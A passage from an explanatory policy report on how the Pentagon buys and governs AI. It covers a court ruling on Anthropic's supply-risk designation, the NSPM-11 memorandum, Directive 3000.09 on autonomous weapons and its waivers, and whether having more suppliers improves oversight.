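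Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the words around "manipulate" narrowed its meaning. Because the list also includes sabotage and malicious functions, she inferred that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

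Her warning seems logically right, because every AI developer shapes its models through training. OpenAI fits the majority's description at least as well as Anthropic if its filters can block a request. Anthropic differed in that it openly refused the Pentagon's terms and asked Palantir a question about the Maduro raid. The majority relied on that record when it found "ample support" for the exclusion, and a supplier with no such history would have a better case against being excluded. The law also permits the Secretary to exclude a company but doesn't require it, so the Pentagon can leave suppliers it likes alone.

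Smack and EdgeRunner currently face little risk, since neither is known to have asked for limits on lawful use. If either did ask, it would be in a weaker position than Anthropic, which has a large civilian business. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. CCIA, a technology trade association, makes a similar complaint, though its members have an interest in keeping control of their contracts.

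The government may not need a designation next time. On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Small Wars Journal adds that the order applies to a "repeated pattern of conduct" and that officials can grant waivers of up to a year. A company might therefore keep its contract after a single disagreement, but few startups would want to take that risk.

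### The military's own rules

If suppliers cannot set limits, more depends on the military's rules. The main one for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its main requirements, according to the U.S. Department of War, are that a weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and must have proved reliable under realistic conditions.

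The directive requires senior review of certain autonomous weapon designs, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Three officials must approve these weapons before development begins: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Michael. A second review takes place before fielding, with the acquisition chief replacing Michael.

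Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship from a sudden mass attack by targeting equipment such as incoming drones or missiles. Michael's example of the sleeping base is close to this case. The Pentagon wrote the exception years ago without knowing when or where such an attack would come, which weakens his argument that nobody can set general limits in advance.

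The review may be less demanding in practice than on paper. The deputy secretary can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need", and Breaking Defense reported an earlier Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had ever had to go through it, either because none had qualified or because those that did had received waivers. The defence act for fiscal 2026 appears to require the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers, but this does not let Congress block them.

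Most of the software discussed here also falls outside the review. The directive covers weapons, while Omega drafts plans and Claude summarised intelligence for people who then made the decisions. The directive does not address surveillance, and it excludes cyber weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Depending on the wording, that could bring software like Omega under the directive.

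The rules may already be changing. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks of a hurried revision if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that Trump's instruction also called for preserving the chain of command, so a new version won't necessarily be looser.

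The Pentagon is not known to have published a revised directive by early December. Congress might act first. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Unlike the directive, a statute would bind the Pentagon until Congress changed it.

### Whether more suppliers would help

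The Pentagon also responded to Anthropic by signing deals with more companies. Toh and Mullins accept that these deals seem to give it more control over how it uses the models. But they argue that the military still mostly rents its AI, which leaves it poorly placed to oversee the models and the data that feed them. Having eight suppliers instead of one reduces the risk of losing access, but it does not let the Pentagon inspect how the models were built.

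Tillipman's objection would apply even if every supplier were reliable. A contract binds only the companies and agencies that sign it, and they can change it without a public debate. OpenAI rewrote its surveillance terms within days, after a user boycott and an open letter from employees at OpenAI and Google. Altman announced the changes on X. Congress had no part in them, though many people may prefer the new terms.

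Diversification solves the problem that Michael describes. If one company withdraws, fails or demands unacceptable terms, the military can move its work to another, as it did when Claude left Maven. Competition also gives the government some power over design. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments can turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements when they buy military AI. The Pentagon could, for example, refuse to buy any on-device model that does not keep a record of its use.

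Competition can also weaken the limits that suppliers set. Altman predicted that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". The more suppliers there are, the less any one of them can achieve by refusing. People who think companies should have no say in military use will welcome that, but it is more worrying for those who think the public rules are too weak, because a supplier's refusal was one of the few other checks.

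Small suppliers do little to change this, since EdgeRunner still depends on larger companies' models. Toh and Mullins would prefer the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee key parts of its AI, starting with the data, while still buying commercial technology. They admit this would be slower and more expensive at first. The Army has made a modest start with its own chatbot, CamoGPT.
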